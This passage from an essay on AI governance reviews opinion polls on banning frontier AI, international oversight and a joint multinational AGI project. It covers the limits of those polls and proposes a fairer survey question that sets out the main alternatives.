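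Party differences are also larger on leadership than on safety. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats considered it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll that month, 83 per cent of Republicans and 88 per cent of Democrats wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An American campaign for an exclusive project would therefore probably win over Republicans more easily by talking about loss of control than about shared ownership.

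### Six countries, including China

Only one of these surveys included people in China. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, presents early results from 45,135 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China. The polling firm Respondi conducted the survey online between June and August 2024.

Respondents compared pairs of international agreements on AI. A computer randomly varied four features of each agreement: how many of the world's 195 countries took part, who led the drafting, who enforced it and which problem it addressed. For example, a respondent might choose between a UN-led agreement among 160 countries with global enforcement and a US-led agreement among 40 countries with none. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one on respondents' choices without asking about it directly.

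People preferred agreements with more countries, and UN leadership was popular across the six countries. They also strongly supported some forms of enforcement. These preferences fit a worldwide body better than MacAskill's US-led project. But most features moved an agreement's likelihood of being chosen only a few percentage points from the 50 per cent expected by chance.

All these agreements would regulate AI, so the experiment tested support for oversight, not joint development. They addressed problems including misuse of personal data, job losses, misinformation and autonomous weapons. Agreements on personal data were especially popular, although respondents more often named weapons or jobs as their top concern. None of the agreements included a ban on frontier training, and support for UN rules on personal data does not imply support for such a ban.

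The Chinese results are harder to interpret because respondents may hesitate to contradict their government. Beijing already supports UN-based governance, so a preference for UN leadership could be sincere, cautious or both. The survey would be better evidence of views on an exclusive project if it had asked people in China whether Moonshot and DeepSeek should stop training their best models.

### Joint builders and bans in separate questions

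A small online study came a little closer to measuring support for the exclusive design. Its 79 American respondents gave the statement "A joint international project would be preferable to a competitive race" average ratings of 5.6 to 6.1 out of 7. They agreed even more strongly that no single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI. The sample was far too small to represent the country, and the statement compared the project only with a race, without specifying that the project would be the only legal builder.

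| Poll | Proposal nearest to the question | What was missing for an exclusive project |
|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues, 2025 | Non-exclusive joint project | A ban on other builders |
| ControlAI, 2025 | Prohibition, within Britain | A treaty and an exempt joint builder |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Prohibition until developers can ensure safety | A treaty and an exempt joint builder |
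| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Prohibition or national standards | A treaty and an exempt joint builder |
| Program for Public Consultation, 2024 | Oversight body | A joint builder and a ban on others |
| Fathom, 2026 | International coordination of a slowdown | A joint builder and a ban on others |
| Gallego and colleagues, 2024 | Oversight body | A joint builder and a ban on others |

Poll results on the separate parts of the proposal do not show how many people support the whole. If 60 per cent of people want a ban on private AGI development and 50 per cent want a joint international project, anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent could want both. The overlap could be small, because some supporters of the ban want nobody to build AGI and some supporters of the joint project want it to compete with the companies.

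### Sponsors and unformed opinions

Sponsors influence results mainly by deciding what to ask. ControlAI asked about the prohibitions and licences it wants, and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked about competition. Since no large organisation campaigns for an exclusive project, nobody has had much reason to pay for a question about one.

A sponsor also chooses when and how to publish. The Future of Life Institute released its survey alongside the Statement on Superintelligence, which it had organised, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Anthropic's survey found public support for government regulation, and the company used the announcement to promote its own policy proposals. Fathom says it takes no corporate money, but it too promotes its own approach to AI governance. The organisations didn't necessarily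 distort the answers, and Anthropic published the unflattering finding that few people trust AI companies.

Many respondents also seem to form an opinion as they answer. In the 2023 survey that asked about a global ban on data centres, 71 per cent supported regulation that slows AI, but 37 per cent opposed it when asked about opposition instead. These figures total 108 per cent, which suggests that some people agree with whatever statement they read. The survey did not define its terms. The typical respondent expected AGI within two years but "human-level" AI in five, even though AGI usually means AI at human level or above.

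The Future of Life Institute's survey shows a similar pattern despite its detailed descriptions. Sixty-four per cent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, but regulating AI like ordinary software was at least as popular. At least a quarter of respondents must therefore have supported both, although ordinary software companies rarely have to prove their products safe before they start work.

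All these surveys also finished before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the company heads' calls for a slower pace. Those events could have made people more willing to accept a single project, or just more eager for the kind of standards they already preferred.

### A question that would test the exclusive design

A fair question would give people all the main alternatives, state at least one advantage and one drawback of each, and make clear that the ban applies to their own country. It might read:

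"Several companies and countries are trying to build AI that could do almost all intellectual work at least as well as people. Experts disagree about how dangerous this would be. Which arrangement would you prefer?"

- Companies and countries build it separately under their own laws. Competition may bring the benefits sooner, but developers may neglect safety to stay ahead.
- Companies and countries build it separately, and international inspectors check them. This may prevent accidents, but inspectors could miss dangerous work.
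- Many countries build it together, and anyone else may build it too. Members share the costs and benefits, but the race continues.
- Many countries build it together, and nobody else may, including your own country's companies and government. This could end the race and share the benefits, but one organisation would hold great power and a country that cheated could get ahead.
- Nobody builds it. This could avoid the danger, but people would give up the benefits and a country that cheated could get ahead.
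- Not sure.

Pollsters should randomize the order of the first five answers and omit the advantages and drawbacks for half the respondents. With 2,000 respondents, a difference of more than about four percentage points between the halves would probably not be due to chance. Pollsters could then ask which other arrangements each person would accept, because an exclusive project might be the first choice of very few people but acceptable to many who prefer inspectors or a complete ban.
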